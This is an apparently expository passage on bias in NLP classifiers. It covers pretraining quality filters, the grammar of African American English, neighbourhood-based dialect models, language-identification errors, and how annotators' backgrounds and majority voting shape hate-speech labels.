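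This is evidence of transfer between topics, not between populations, because the subject changed while the language and the annotators' country stayed the same. To test transfer between populations, researchers could keep the topic fixed, for example by training a model on cancer headlines from American outlets and testing it on cancer headlines from Nigerian ones, with Nigerian readers supplying the reactions. The 574 extra examples taught the model about cancer news, but they might not help with outlets, rumours or health agencies it had never encountered.

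The rise to 87.0 also applies only to predicting whether a headline was real news or misinformation, which the team took from its sources. The model improved much less at predicting what the annotators themselves believed, where the same 574 examples raised its score from 54.4 to 66.8. So even though all the annotators were American, the model learned to classify cancer news more easily than to predict how people would judge it.

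### Newspaper prose as a measure of quality

News text also influences classifiers built on pretrained language models, even if the classifiers' developers never use a headline dataset. Language model developers often use an automatic quality filter to choose web pages for pretraining. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) studied the filter used for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, by rebuilding it from OpenAI's published description.

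The filter is a text classifier. Its positive examples are Wikipedia articles, books and web pages that Reddit users had shared and upvoted, and its negative examples are random web pages. It learns which words and short phrases distinguish the two sets, then estimates the probability that a new page is "high quality". In an open copy of the Reddit-linked collection, 1% of websites supplied 75% of the documents. The ten largest sources included the BBC, the Guardian, the Washington Post, the New York Times, Reuters and HuffPost. Some of the outlets that dominate headline datasets therefore also helped define what the filter treats as high quality.

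Gururangan and colleagues ran the filter on 910,000 articles from student newspapers at 1,410 American high schools to see whose writing it scores highly. The articles scored lower than professional news, as expected of amateur writing about school life. The team then compared 968 of the schools using census and education data. With the other factors held constant, scores were higher for newspapers from larger schools, public schools, and areas that were more urban, better educated and more expensive to buy a home in.

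Most of these effects were small individually. On a scale of 0 to 100, the average score rose by one point with each doubling of local home values, or with each 17-percentage-point increase in the share of adults with a degree. The difference between a wholly rural and a wholly urban county was about seven points. By the same estimates, a school in a wholly urban county with four times as many students, homes worth four times as much, and a share of graduates 50 percentage points higher would score about 13 points more than a school in a wholly rural county.

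However, these factors explained only 14% of the variation in scores between schools, so a school's location and wealth poorly predict its newspaper's score. Subject matter had larger effects. Among opinion pieces, those entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and using words such as "I" or "you" lowered the score by five points. The data also describe neighbourhoods and counties rather than the students who wrote the articles. All the newspapers used the same website template, so the sample excludes schools with no online paper.

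The filter's scores did not match other standards of good writing. Articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets received similar scores. In essays from an English test for non-native speakers, the examiners' marks correlated only weakly (0.12) with the filter's scores, which were much more strongly related to the essay question. Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays scored lower than fan fiction. The filter evidently measures how closely a text resembles its positive examples. A developer who treats this resemblance as general quality will discard some accurate and skilful writing because it is personal, local or in a less favoured genre.

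The argument for filters is that random web pages include spam, copied privacy policies, computer code, pornography and hate speech, and a model trained on all of it would probably be worse for everyone. Gururangan and colleagues accept that some selection is unavoidable. They did not train language models with and without the rejected articles, so they cannot say how much the filter harms later classifiers or which people it harms.

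Developers can remove spam, code and duplicate pages with rules written for that purpose, rather than with a filter that favors newspaper prose. Narrow rules have side effects too. Gururangan and colleagues cite earlier research in which a filter that removed pages containing listed "bad words" disproportionately excluded text by and about minority groups. Developers can check for such effects by running a filter on writing from the people their classifier is meant to serve and reading what it rejects.

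## Dialect, standard English and how software tells them apart

A dialect is a variety of a language with its own regular grammar, sounds and vocabulary, tied to a region or community. A standard variety is the dialect that schools, publishers and governments treat as correct. In the United States this is Standard American English (SAE), the dialect of most news headlines. Its status comes from those institutions, and linguists do not consider its grammar better than that of other dialects.

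An accent is a way of pronouncing a language, and slang is informal vocabulary that often goes out of fashion. A register is a style suited to a situation. The same person might write "I regret that I cannot attend" to an employer and "can't make it, sorry" to a friend, and both are standard English. In the tweet "Bored af den my phone finna die!!!", "af" is slang, "den" reflects an accent, and "finna" belongs to the grammar of African American English (AAE).

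Code-switching means moving between languages or dialects. Someone in Delhi might write "Call me later, main office mein hoon", switching to Hindi for "I'm in the office". Many African Americans speak African American English with their families and Standard American English at work.

### The grammar of African American English

In African American English (AAE), "he be driving" means that he drives regularly, whether or not he is doing so now. Linguists call this habitual "be", and a reader who takes it for a mistaken "is" will misunderstand the sentence. "He driving" means that he is driving now. Completive "done" marks something as finished, as in "I done laughed so hard that I'm weak". AAE also has rules about where speakers can leave out "is". They can omit it in "he driving", where speakers of Standard American English (SAE) could shorten it to "he's", but they keep it at the end of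 "I know where he is", where SAE speakers cannot shorten it either.

Many people nevertheless regard AAE as careless English. Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues argue in *Language (Technology) is Power* (2020) that this belief helps justify racial hierarchies, and that researchers who treat AAE as just another difficult kind of text ignore what its speakers experience.

Dialect is not the same as race. Some African Americans do not speak African American English (AAE), and some people of other backgrounds do. Jørgensen, Hovy and Søgaard (2015), in *Challenges of studying and processing dialects in social media*, mention Latinos in North Carolina who use AAE features as cultural markers.

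AAE also varies from place to place. Masis, Eggleston and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Morphosyntactic Variation in African American English on Twitter*, trained a classifier for each of 18 grammatical features and ran them on 224 million geotagged American tweets from 2011 to 2015. They then combined the features into one score. In areas where 15% to 25% of residents were African American, the score averaged 2.6 in the rural South, 1.3 in Southern metropolitan areas and 0.4 in Northeastern ones. Early linguists had mostly studied inner cities, so they missed the rural South, where people seem to use these features most.

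### English outside the United States

Several countries have their own standard English. Indian newspapers write "lakh" for 100,000, and Indian office workers "prepone" a meeting when they move it to an earlier time. A Nigerian who leaves the room saying "I'm coming" means "I'll be right back". Singaporeans use a standard close to British English in formal settings and a colloquial variety, often called Singlish, among friends. In Singlish, "Can lah" means roughly "Yes, that's fine".

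Nigerian Pidgin takes most of its vocabulary from English but has a different grammar, as in "How you dey?" for "How are you?" Despite the name "Pidgin", many linguists class it as a creole, a language that grew out of contact between speakers of different languages and that children learn from birth. Nigerians often switch between Pidgin, English and another language such as Yoruba, sometimes within one post. Software designed on the assumption that each post is in one language, or that only one kind of English is correct, will have trouble with such writing.

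### Estimating dialect from a neighbourhood

Twitter profiles rarely state a user's race or dialect, so Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016) used location as a clue in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*. They started with an archive of 16 billion tweets from 2013, of which 90 million had coordinates in the United States. To focus on casual conversation, they removed retweets, tweets with links or several hashtags, and tweets by anyone with 1,000 or more followers. This left 59.2 million tweets by 2.8 million users.

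They then matched each tweet to its census block group, an area that typically has 600 to 3,000 residents, and looked up the percentages of residents who were white, Black, Hispanic and Asian. They averaged each percentage over all of a user's tweets, and they describe the four averages as a rough proxy for the user's likely background and neighbourhood.

Next, a statistical model learned which words go with which shares. It has four categories of language, one for each group, and is a mixed-membership model, which means that one tweet can contain words from several categories. The program gives every word in every tweet a category, then goes through all the words again and again, drawing a new category for each word with these probabilities:

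P(*k*) ∝ [(N(*w*,*k*) + β/V) ÷ (N(*k*) + β)] × [(N(*m*,*k*) + α × π(*u*,*k*)) ÷ (N(*m*) + α)]

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The program calculates the right-hand side for all four categories, then scales the results to add up to 1. The first bracket is the share of category *k*'s words that are this word. N(*w*,*k*) is the number of times the word is currently assigned to category *k* anywhere in the collection, and N(*k*) is the number of all words assigned to that category. V is the number of different words, and β is a constant that keeps any share from being zero.

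The second bracket combines the categories of the tweet's other words with the makeup of the user's neighbourhood. N(*m*) is the number of other words in the tweet, N(*m*,*k*) is how many of those are in category *k*, and π(*u*,*k*) is group *k*'s share of the user's neighbourhood. The team set α, the weight of the neighbourhood, to 10.

Suppose a user from a neighbourhood that is 30% Black writes a five-word tweet, and four of the words are currently in categories other than the African American one. For the fifth word, the second bracket is (0 + 3) ÷ (4 + 10), or 21%. If that word were equally common in all categories, it would have a 21% chance of joining the African American category. "Sholl", a spelling of "sure", is about 1,800 times as common in that category as in the others, so its chance would be over 99%.

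The team ran 300 passes and averaged the last 50 to calculate what share of each user's words belonged to each category. They kept users with at least 80% of their words in the African American category and less than 5% in the Hispanic and Asian categories combined, which gave 830,000 "AA-aligned" tweets. The same procedure gave 7.3 million "white-aligned" tweets.

The team tested whether the first collection contained AAE by looking for features that linguists had described. Of 31 spellings that reflect AAE pronunciation, such as "iont" for "I don't", 30 were at least as common in the African American category as elsewhere. The exception, "brotha", had passed into general use. Habitual "be" was 12 times as frequent in the AA-aligned tweets as in the white-aligned ones, completive "done" 9 times, and "gone" or "gon" as a future marker 14 times.

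The grammatical results are the stronger evidence, because the model ignores word order and so could not have learned these constructions directly. But they describe the collection as a whole, and a construction can be 12 times as frequent and still be absent from most of the tweets. All three constructions were most common in tweets that scored between 0.7 and 0.8 for African American language, and rarer above that. The drop may be due to the highest-scoring tweets being shorter, but it still means that a higher score does not always indicate more AAE.

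### What happened to the tweets in standard software

Blodgett and colleagues ran langid.py, the program that classified the phone tweet as Danish, on both collections. It classified 13.2% of the AA-aligned tweets as non-English, and 7.6% of the white-aligned ones. Twitter's own detector showed a similar gap. The team read 300 of the tweets that these programs had labelled non-English and found only three that were clearly in another language.

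They also tested SyntaxNet, Google's program for finding grammatical relations such as which noun is a verb's subject. An annotator marked the relations of the main word in 100 tweets from each collection, without knowing which collection a tweet came from. SyntaxNet found 64.0% of these relations in the AA-aligned tweets and 80.4% in the white-aligned ones. A program from Stanford found 50.0% and 71.0%. For a later study, *Twitter Universal Dependency Parsing for African-American and Mainstream American English* (2018), Blodgett, Wei and O'Connor annotated 500 tweets, half of them in AAE, so that developers could test and improve such programs.

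The team reduced the language-identification errors by combining langid.py with the dialect model. When langid.py rejected a tweet, this ensemble still accepted it as English if the dialect model's African American, Hispanic and white shares added up to at least 90%. In a test on 2.2 million tweets from 2014, recall of English rose from 80.1% to 99.5% among tweets that the model scored above 80% for African American language. These figures are "imputed", because the team assumed that all the tweets in this group were English.

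The 99.5% is weaker evidence than it appears because the team used the same model to choose the test tweets and to decide which rejected ones to accept after all. Any tweet that the model scored above 90% for African American language would pass automatically, so the result cannot show how the ensemble handles AAE that the model fails to recognise. The team did, however, read samples of up to 200 accepted tweets from each group. Every tweet whose language they could determine was English, so the ensemble seems to accept very little foreign text.

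Blodgett and O'Connor repeated the language test in 2017 with commercial services. On tweets of five words or fewer, IBM's service recognised 62.8% of the AA-aligned tweets as English and 77.9% of the white-aligned ones, while Microsoft's recognised 87.6% and 94.2%. Microsoft's gap fell below half a percentage point for tweets of more than ten words. Short tweets matter because they make up 41.7% of the AA-aligned messages.

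### How filters remove a dialect before training

At langid.py's error rates, a researcher who filtered 1,000 tweets from each collection for English would keep 868 AA-aligned tweets and 924 white-aligned ones. Testing on held-out data would not reveal the loss, because the test tweets would have passed through the same filter.

Even researchers who study AAE have lost data by filtering it with language-identification software. Jørgensen and colleagues collected tweets containing spellings such as "skreet" for "street", but kept only those that langid.py classified as English.

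Filters for pretraining data act on far more text. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) examined C4, a collection of web pages that Google built for its T5 language model. Google had removed every page containing a word from a list of "bad" words. Dodge and colleagues applied the 2016 dialect model to the pages before and after this step. The filter had removed 42% of the pages the model classified as AAE and 32% of those it classified as Hispanic-aligned, but only 6.2% of the white-aligned ones. AAE made up 0.07% of what remained.

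In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) used the same model on 12 pretraining collections. The share of AAE ranged from 0.007% to 0.18%, excluding one collection that consists only of educational pages. They call this underrepresentation relative to the US population. That comparison is doubtful because many Black Americans do not speak AAE, and those who do may write their web pages in SAE. A better comparison would be the share of AAE in everything Americans publish online, which is unknown.

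Deas and colleagues also asked three native AAE speakers to read C4 pages that the model had classified as AAE. The table shows how often they found any AAE feature.

| Model's AAE score | Pages in C4 | Pages with AAE features, according to the readers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 41,930 | 44.7% |
| 0.6–0.7 | 12,913 | 36.3% |
| 0.7–0.8 | 4,319 | 36.7% |
| 0.8–0.9 | 922 | 30.9% |
| 0.9 and above | 120 | 23.0% |

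On web pages, the model was wrong more often than right, and pages with higher scores were less likely to be in AAE. Many of the pages it wrongly selected were lists of search terms or names of artists such as the rapper Lil Wayne. It was trained on tweets, where such names were probably associated with particular neighbourhoods. Weighted by the number of pages, the readers confirmed about 42% of the selected pages as AAE, so the count of AAE pages in C4 is probably too high. But they read only pages that the model had selected, so they could not tell how much AAE it missed.

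Much of the real AAE was unlike everyday speech. The readers judged that 51% of the C4 pages containing AAE features were probably not written by native speakers. Most of these looked machine-written, and some came from companies imitating AAE in advertisements. About 12% of the pages that the model had selected from C4 also shared long phrases with hip-hop lyrics. A language model trained on this material would learn AAE largely from songs and imitations.

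Deas and colleagues then tested 16 automatic filters, including recent ones that use large language models to judge quality. Thirteen gave lower scores to AAE pages than to white-aligned ones. However, the researchers chose the AAE pages by requiring a model score of at least 0.8, the range where readers of C4 had found AAE in fewer than a third of pages. If the other pages were mostly lists of search terms, rejecting them was reasonable. The same doubt applies to the 42% that the word list removed from C4. The tests on tweets are better evidence that filters remove AAE, because the model was built for tweets and people read many of the rejected ones.

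Language filters also affect English from outside the United States. For *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) collected pages from 10.3 million websites with an "about" page and used the descriptions on those "about" pages to work out where the sites came from. One language filter was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with Eastern Asia as one associated with Northern Europe. Part of this gap came from subject matter, since many Eastern Asian sites sold equipment. After the team controlled for topic and length, however, all four language filters still scored Asian pages lowest.

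Lucy and colleagues found two causes. The filters misclassified some English as another language, especially when it contained names of local people, places or products. Other pages did mix languages, either by code-switching or by printing a translation beside the English. The filters could therefore remove the English text of a Singaporean shop that addresses its customers in English and Chinese. The researchers started with pages that one of these filters had scored as more likely English than not, so they could not count the pages it had rejected outright.

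### How far the dialect estimate can be trusted

A tweet's location is an uncertain indicator of its author's race. People tweet from work and while travelling, and few block groups have residents of only one race. With α at 10, the model also gives the neighbourhood as much weight as ten words, while the average tweet in the team's samples had 9.4. A user in a 95% Black neighbourhood who used only words equally common in every category would pass the 80% threshold on location alone. For this reason Blodgett and O'Connor hesitated to call the two collections "AAE" and "SAE".

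Neighbourhoods are still informative about groups. When Masis and colleagues measured AAE by grammar instead of vocabulary, the African American share of the local population explained most of the variation in their score. They also used geotagged tweets, whose authors differ from other Twitter users.

The tweets also date from 2013. Words from AAE regularly spread to other speakers, as "brotha" already had, so the model would probably classify some of today's general slang as AAE. Building a new version the same way would be difficult, because Twitter announced in June 2019 that it would remove precise location tags, according to *Changes in Twitter geolocations* (2021).

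Spelling is an unreliable guide to speech. Jørgensen and colleagues estimate that about one in twenty tweets containing "bafroom" quotes or discusses the pronunciation, sometimes to mock it. A model that looks at words one at a time is also likely to miss AAE sentences such as "He be driving", in which every word is ordinary. The grammar detectors that Masis and colleagues used are better suited to such sentences.

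The model also has no category for most other varieties of English. Deas and colleagues found song lyrics in their AAE pages that included the line "You go dey hear", Nigerian Pidgin for "You will be hearing". Their readers also found text in Hawaiian Creole. A researcher who used the model on posts from Lagos could easily mistake Nigerian writing for African American writing.

Some alternatives have better information about the speakers. *Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation* (2023) combines tweets from the 2016 collection with interview transcripts, focus groups in Harlem, and Reddit threads open only to Black users and other users of colour. These alternatives are much smaller, and people may speak differently in an interview than they write online.

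### Research that depends on the estimate

Much of the research on dialect and classifiers depends on this one model. In *A Survey of Race, Racism, and Anti-Racism in NLP*, Field, Waseem and colleagues (2021) reviewed 79 papers that discuss race and found that nine used the tweets or the model. They describe the collection as the basis of most work on performance gaps at the time, even though its creators did not intend it for inferring anyone's race. Davidson and colleagues used the collection to test abuse classifiers, counting users as likely Black if their tweets averaged at least 80% African American language. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021) uses the model to label tweets as AAE in attempts to correct such classifiers.

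Researchers still use the model. *How AI Fails* (2025) took 10,000 tweets from each group at the 80% threshold and labelled them AAE and SAE. *Artificial Impressions* (2025) uses 200 from each group to study how language models judge writers. Its stated reason is to ensure that real speakers of each variety wrote the texts, but the model cannot ensure this.

Mistakes in the estimate can make the gaps these studies report too small. Suppose a fifth of the AA-aligned tweets were really in SAE and langid.py rejected 7.6% of those, as it did with white-aligned tweets. To reach the overall rate of 13.2%, it would have to reject 14.6% of the tweets in AAE, so the true gap would be larger than the measured one.

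The error can also go the other way if the words that make a tweet look like AAE are the ones that trigger a classifier. A tweet might score highly for AAE because it contains a swear word that was common in Black neighbourhoods in 2013. If an abuse classifier then flagged the tweet for that word, the result would be weak evidence of how the classifier treats AAE grammar. To separate the effect of swearing from that of dialect, researchers need to compare tweets that contain the same swear words but differ in dialect.

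## Who labels the data, and whether their background changes the labels

Tweets in African American English (AAE) that get past the language filters may be labelled by someone on another continent. Crowd workers from 114 countries labelled Founta and colleagues' English tweets. Nearly half of the workers were Venezuelan, 6.3% came from Egypt and 4% from India. More than half reported an annual income below €10,000. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues, 2025) examined a collection of tweets labelled for sexism. Only 73 of the 302 people who labelled its English tweets came from English-speaking countries.

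These annotators may read English very well, but the evidence is mixed on whether other people would have labelled the same tweets differently.

### Why annotators disagree

Suppose several people label the post "They should all go home". One makes an error by clicking the wrong button. Another thinks the post is about a losing football team, while a third thinks it is about immigrants. The post is ambiguous, and either reading is reasonable. Two more people agree that it is about immigrants but disagree about whether it is hateful or a political opinion.

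A majority vote among more annotators would correct the error, and seeing the rest of the conversation would clear up the ambiguity, but neither would settle the disagreement about immigration. A dataset usually records only the labels, so a researcher who sees a split vote often cannot tell what caused it.

### What a majority vote does to a minority

Most datasets give each post a single label, chosen by majority vote. Suppose five people label a post that mocks the clothing of a religious minority. The two who belong to that minority call it hateful, and the other three call it harmless. The dataset records "harmless", as it would if all five had agreed. If this happened with 1,000 similar posts, 40% of the individual judgements would be "hateful", but every label would be "harmless".

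Annotators usually come from a larger pool, so the makeup of each panel varies. If a share *p* of the pool would call a post hateful, the probability that at least three of five randomly chosen annotators do so is:

P(hateful label) = 10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵

| Share of the pool that would call the post hateful | Probability of a "hateful" label |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9% |
| 20% | 5.8% |
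| 40% | 31.7% |
| 60% | 68.3% |

The same formula explains why researchers use majority votes. If each annotator makes a careless mistake 10% of the time, a panel of five gets the label wrong only 0.9% of the time. But the vote removes the judgement of a 10% minority just as often as it removes mistakes. Larger panels outvote minorities even more often. With 25 annotators, a view held by 20% of the pool would win less than once in a thousand votes.

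At least four of the five annotators agreed on 55.9% of Founta and colleagues' tweets. For the other 44.1%, changing a single vote could have produced a different label or a tie.

### Rulebooks and opinions

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways of labelling. In prescriptive annotation, annotators apply a rulebook whether or not they agree with it. A platform needs this kind of label to enforce its hate speech policy. In descriptive annotation, annotators give their own views, which a researcher would need to find out what Nigerians consider hateful.

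To test how much instructions matter, the team gave the same 200 tweets from the Davidson collection to three groups of 20 people. The table shows how often two members of a group agreed on average, along with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and 1 means complete agreement.

| Instructions | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
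| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply the criteria for hate speech, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Annotators who received only a short definition agreed with each other no more than those who gave their own opinions. Founta and colleagues gave their annotators a brief definition of each label, so the resulting labels probably reflect personal views more than a shared rule.

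Detailed guidelines make labels consistent, but not necessarily good. Twenty people who followed a rule that all swearing is hateful would agree almost perfectly. A rulebook also shifts much of the influence from the annotators to the people who write it, and Röttger and colleagues warn that these people may disregard minority views if marginalised people are not among them. The advantage of a rulebook is that outsiders can read the rules and object to them.

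Descriptive labels are more like survey answers, so it matters a great deal who gives them. Röttger and colleagues estimate that capturing a representative range of opinion on each post would take dozens or hundreds of annotators from the relevant population. Most datasets have far fewer per post.

### The same posts in five countries

*Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2023) introduces CREHate, a dataset of 1,580 posts built to test how much annotators' nationality affects their labels. The researchers took 980 posts from an existing, mainly North American collection and gathered 150 each from Australia, Britain, Singapore and South Africa, using words that people there had named as potentially hateful. Five people from each of these four countries and five from the United States then labelled every post, and the majority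 in each country determined that country's label. A total of 1,061 people took part.

The labels from all five countries matched on 56.2% of the posts, and those from four of the five matched on another 25.5%. Australian and British labels matched most often, on 83.7% of posts, and Singaporean and South African labels least often, on 74.0%. The average across all pairs of countries was 78.8%.

Two panels of five annotators would often disagree even if nationality made no difference. To measure this, Lee and colleagues repeatedly drew two random panels from each post's 25 labels, ignoring nationality. These panels agreed on 81% of posts on average. An average pair of countries agreed about two percentage points less often than that. Singapore and South Africa agreed about seven points less often, a gap far too large to be chance. But the random panels mixed nationalities, so they are an imperfect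 benchmark. Comparing two separate panels from the same country would be better, but would have required more annotators.

Culture may not explain all of the difference between Singapore's labels and those from the other countries. Lee and colleagues recruited Singaporeans through a platform they used for no other country, and its users may be unusual. Singaporeans also agreed with one another less than annotators from any other country did, which makes their majority labels less stable.

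Annotators can also label a post differently because they understand it differently, rather than because their values differ. One joke implicitly compares the residents of Harlem, a historically Black part of New York, to monkeys. The annotator groups from four countries labelled it hateful, but the South African group did not. The joke never mentions race, so people who knew nothing about Harlem could easily have missed its meaning. When two of the researchers classified the likely causes of disagreement in 400 posts, they attributed 44.3% to ambiguity, especially sarcasm, and 37.5% to subjective factors such as annotators' opinions on divisive topics. These proportions are rough because the two initially agreed only moderately about the causes.

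Lee and colleagues also asked language models to label the posts without any training examples. The table shows the percentage of posts on which two OpenAI models from 2023 matched each country's labels.

| | US | Britain | Australia | South Africa | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 80.6 | 79.7 | 78.0 | 78.0 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 70.6 | 72.5 | 72.4 | 69.3 | 71.9 |

They conclude that the GPT models favour the core English-speaking countries (the United States, Britain and Australia), but GPT-4 matched South African labels as often as Australian ones, and GPT-3.5 matched Singaporean labels more often than American ones. GPT-4's lower accuracy for Singapore is the clearest result. Unstable labels cannot fully explain it, because on posts where all five of a country's annotators agreed, GPT-4's accuracy was still only 87.1% for Singapore, compared with 95.3% for the United States.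 Telling GPT-4 to judge whether a post was hateful "in Singapore" did not help.

### Offensiveness in 21 countries

For *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) asked 4,309 people in 21 countries to rate English comments on a five-point scale, from not offensive at all to extremely offensive. All the raters reported a high level of English. The team grouped the countries into eight regions and measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

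Agreement within regions was only 0.09 to 0.14, and agreement between each region and the others was 0.09 to 0.11. The difference was largest in sub-Saharan Africa, where agreement was 0.14 within the region and 0.10 with other regions. In the region around China, both figures were 0.09. Davani and colleagues also sorted people into six groups by their answers to a questionnaire on moral values. Agreement within these groups ranged from 0.07 to 0.18, so people in some groups agreed more than people in any region did, and people in others agreed less.

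Agreement was low partly because the team deliberately chose divisive comments. They drew half the comments mainly from ones that earlier annotators had disagreed about, and another 40% mentioned a religion, gender or sexual orientation. Majorities in North America, Latin America, Oceania and the Arab countries rated one comment, a complaint about transgender athletes and feminism, as offensive, while majorities in the other four regions did not. If a dataset were labelled in only one region, this comment's label could depend on which region was chosen. But each comment had about 32 ratings, or roughly four per region, so a regional split over a single comment could easily be chance.

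Participants could also say they did not understand a comment. Those in North America, Oceania and Western Europe did so about 6% of the time, compared with 2% in sub-Saharan Africa. Americans seem unlikely to have understood English comments less well. People elsewhere may have been more reluctant to admit confusion, in which case more of their labels would be guesses.

### What annotators believe

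Where people live is only a rough guide to what they believe. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) measured beliefs directly. They recruited 641 Americans, of whom 85% were white and 59% liberal, and asked them to rate 15 posts. Five posts were anti-Black, five were in African American English (AAE) and five contained swearing. Participants also answered questions about politics, free speech and race, including some that measured racist beliefs, such as denying that racial inequality exists.

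People with stronger racist beliefs rated anti-Black posts as less racist. The correlation was −0.57, so these beliefs account for about a third of the variation in ratings. The same people rated AAE posts as slightly more racist, but the correlation was only 0.09, accounting for less than 1% of the variation. No measured trait was significantly related to how offensive people found the AAE posts.

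White and Black participants did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the AAE posts (the difference was 0.14 standard deviations). Only about 83 participants were Black, so the study may have been too small to detect a modest difference. It also did not establish how many of those participants spoke AAE.

In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts. Conservatives rated AAE posts as more offensive and more racist than liberals did, with regression coefficients of 0.14 and 0.21. For posts containing a slur that many Black speakers have reclaimed, the coefficient for racism was 0.47. The political gap may therefore have more to do with this word than with AAE grammar. Sap and colleagues used the 2016 dialect model to select the AAE posts, so some may not have been in AAE.

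### The evidence that background matters little

The ecological fallacy is assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) tested whether knowing annotators' groups helps predict their individual labels. It used 111,780 labels from 5,002 Americans, who judged whether online comments were toxic.

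Their basic model had a shared language model and a separate final layer for each annotator, trained on that person's labels. They then added layers for groups defined by gender, age, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they shuffled people among the groups at random. For women, the average F1 score was 62.2 without group layers, 62.3 with real gender groups and 62.4 with shuffled ones. None of the four traits produced a significant improvement for any group.

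This is good evidence that demographic information adds little once a model has seen how a person labels other comments. It doesn't show that groups have the same average opinions, and Orlikowski and colleagues did not study majority labels. All their annotators were American, so the experiment could not test the effect of nationality.

In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) compared how annotators' traits and more than 300 features of the text affected the labels. They analysed four datasets, including D3CODE, with a regression that gave each annotator a separate baseline, since some people rate more harshly than others. In the two datasets they analysed in full, no demographic trait or attitude had a clear effect on its own. Text features, such as the number of slurs or negative words, accounted for 5 of the 7 clear effects in one dataset and 11 of the 15 in the other.

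The remaining effects depended on both a trait of the annotator and the type of wording. In POPQUORN, a dataset of Reddit comments rated for offensiveness, hateful words raised older annotators' ratings more than younger ones'. In D3CODE, about 40% of the clear effects were of this kind. Averaging over all comments could hide such effects, because annotators' backgrounds may matter only for certain texts.

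Maurer and colleagues also reproduced an earlier analysis of POPQUORN that had found significant effects of race and age, but none of these effects remained significant once they added the personal baselines. The estimates hardly changed. On the five-point scale, the coefficient for Black annotators went from 0.183 to 0.187, but its standard error rose from 0.045 to 0.160. The earlier analysis had treated the 13,036 ratings as independent, although they came from only 262 people. With the larger error, the true coefficient could plausibly be anywhere from −0.13 to 0.50, so the dataset is too small to show whether there is a racial difference.

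Mohammadi and colleagues found that the sexism labels depended mostly on the tweet being labeled. By the usual formula for their type of model, differences between tweets account for 79% of the variation in labels, and differences between individual annotators account for 13%. The remaining 8%, which they attribute to demographics and residual error together, does not measure the influence of demographics, because the formula sets the residual error at a fixed size that accounts for all of it.

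Two of their estimates imply very large effects. The odds that an annotator in Africa labelled a tweet sexist were 0.06 times those for an annotator in Europe, and the odds for Black annotators were 5.5 times those for white ones. Multiplying the two gives a Black annotator in Africa about 0.3 times the odds of a white annotator in Europe. If most of the Black annotators lived in Africa, the study could not reliably separate the effects of race and region, and both estimates may be exaggerated.

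### How weak traits can change majority labels

An annotator's trait can be nearly useless for predicting individual labels and still affect a dataset's final labels. Suppose that, in two equally sized groups, 60% of group A and 40% of group B would call a post hateful. Group membership then accounts for only 4% of the variation in individual labels. Two people from the same group would agree 52% of the time, compared with 48% for two people from different groups. But if the majority vote decides the label, large panels from the two groups would almost always give opposite labels. Panels of five would label the post hateful 68.3% of the time if they came from group A and 31.7% if they came from group B.

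These invented figures are close to those in real datasets. In *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) estimated how much of the disagreement over the same text a single demographic trait could explain. The most that any trait explained was 6.2% in D3CODE, 2.6% in POPQUORN and 1.7% in a dataset of chatbot conversations. Pairs of annotators from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than pairs from different groups.

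Averaging many people's answers tends to cancel out individual quirks but not differences between groups. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern when they gave language models the annotators' demographic details. For models that had received instructions but no further training, accuracy on individual labels barely rose, from 58.7% to 58.8%, but the mean squared error in predicting a post's average rating across all its annotators fell by a third, from 0.191 to 0.128. Orlikowski and colleagues' result for individuals is therefore compatible with Lee and colleagues' result for countries.

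### From unrepresentative annotators to a biased classifier

A common argument is that annotators are unrepresentative, so their labels are biased, so a classifier trained on those labels is biased too. It depends on four claims:

1. The annotators differ from the people whose judgement the labels are meant to record.
2. The two sets of people would judge the posts differently.
3. The difference survives the vote and makes the labels wrong by the intended standard.
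4. The classifier learns the wrong labels and applies them to new posts.

Whether annotators need to be representative depends on what the labels are for. Founta and colleagues' crowd workers do not represent American Twitter users, and the 80 people who judged headlines for Gabriel and colleagues do not represent newspaper readers in Nigeria. But if annotators are applying a platform's rulebook, they only need to understand the posts and the rules, not represent anyone's opinions.

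A difference in annotators' backgrounds is also weak evidence that they judge posts differently. The evidence that background affects labels is strong for racist beliefs when annotators label anti-Black posts, moderate for country, and inconsistent for gender, age and race. The closest evidence for the Venezuelan crowd workers comes from D3CODE, where agreement was 0.13 among Latin Americans and 0.11 between them and people elsewhere. This suggests that the average difference is small, although it could be much larger for tweets that depend on American slang.

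The majority vote then determines how many labels change. Suppose two groups differ by ten percentage points in how many members would call a post hateful. If the shares are 5% and 15%, panels of five from either group would nearly always label the post harmless, and the probability of a hateful label would differ by less than three points. If the shares are 45% and 55%, it would differ by about 19 points. Unrepresentative annotators therefore affect labels most on divisive posts. Even then, we can call a changed label biased only if we can say whose judgement should have counted.

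Finally, labels that change with the annotator's background add only noise, not a consistent bias, unless the changes are related to the wording of the posts. If they cluster on one word, such as a reclaimed slur, the classifier can easily learn to flag that word.

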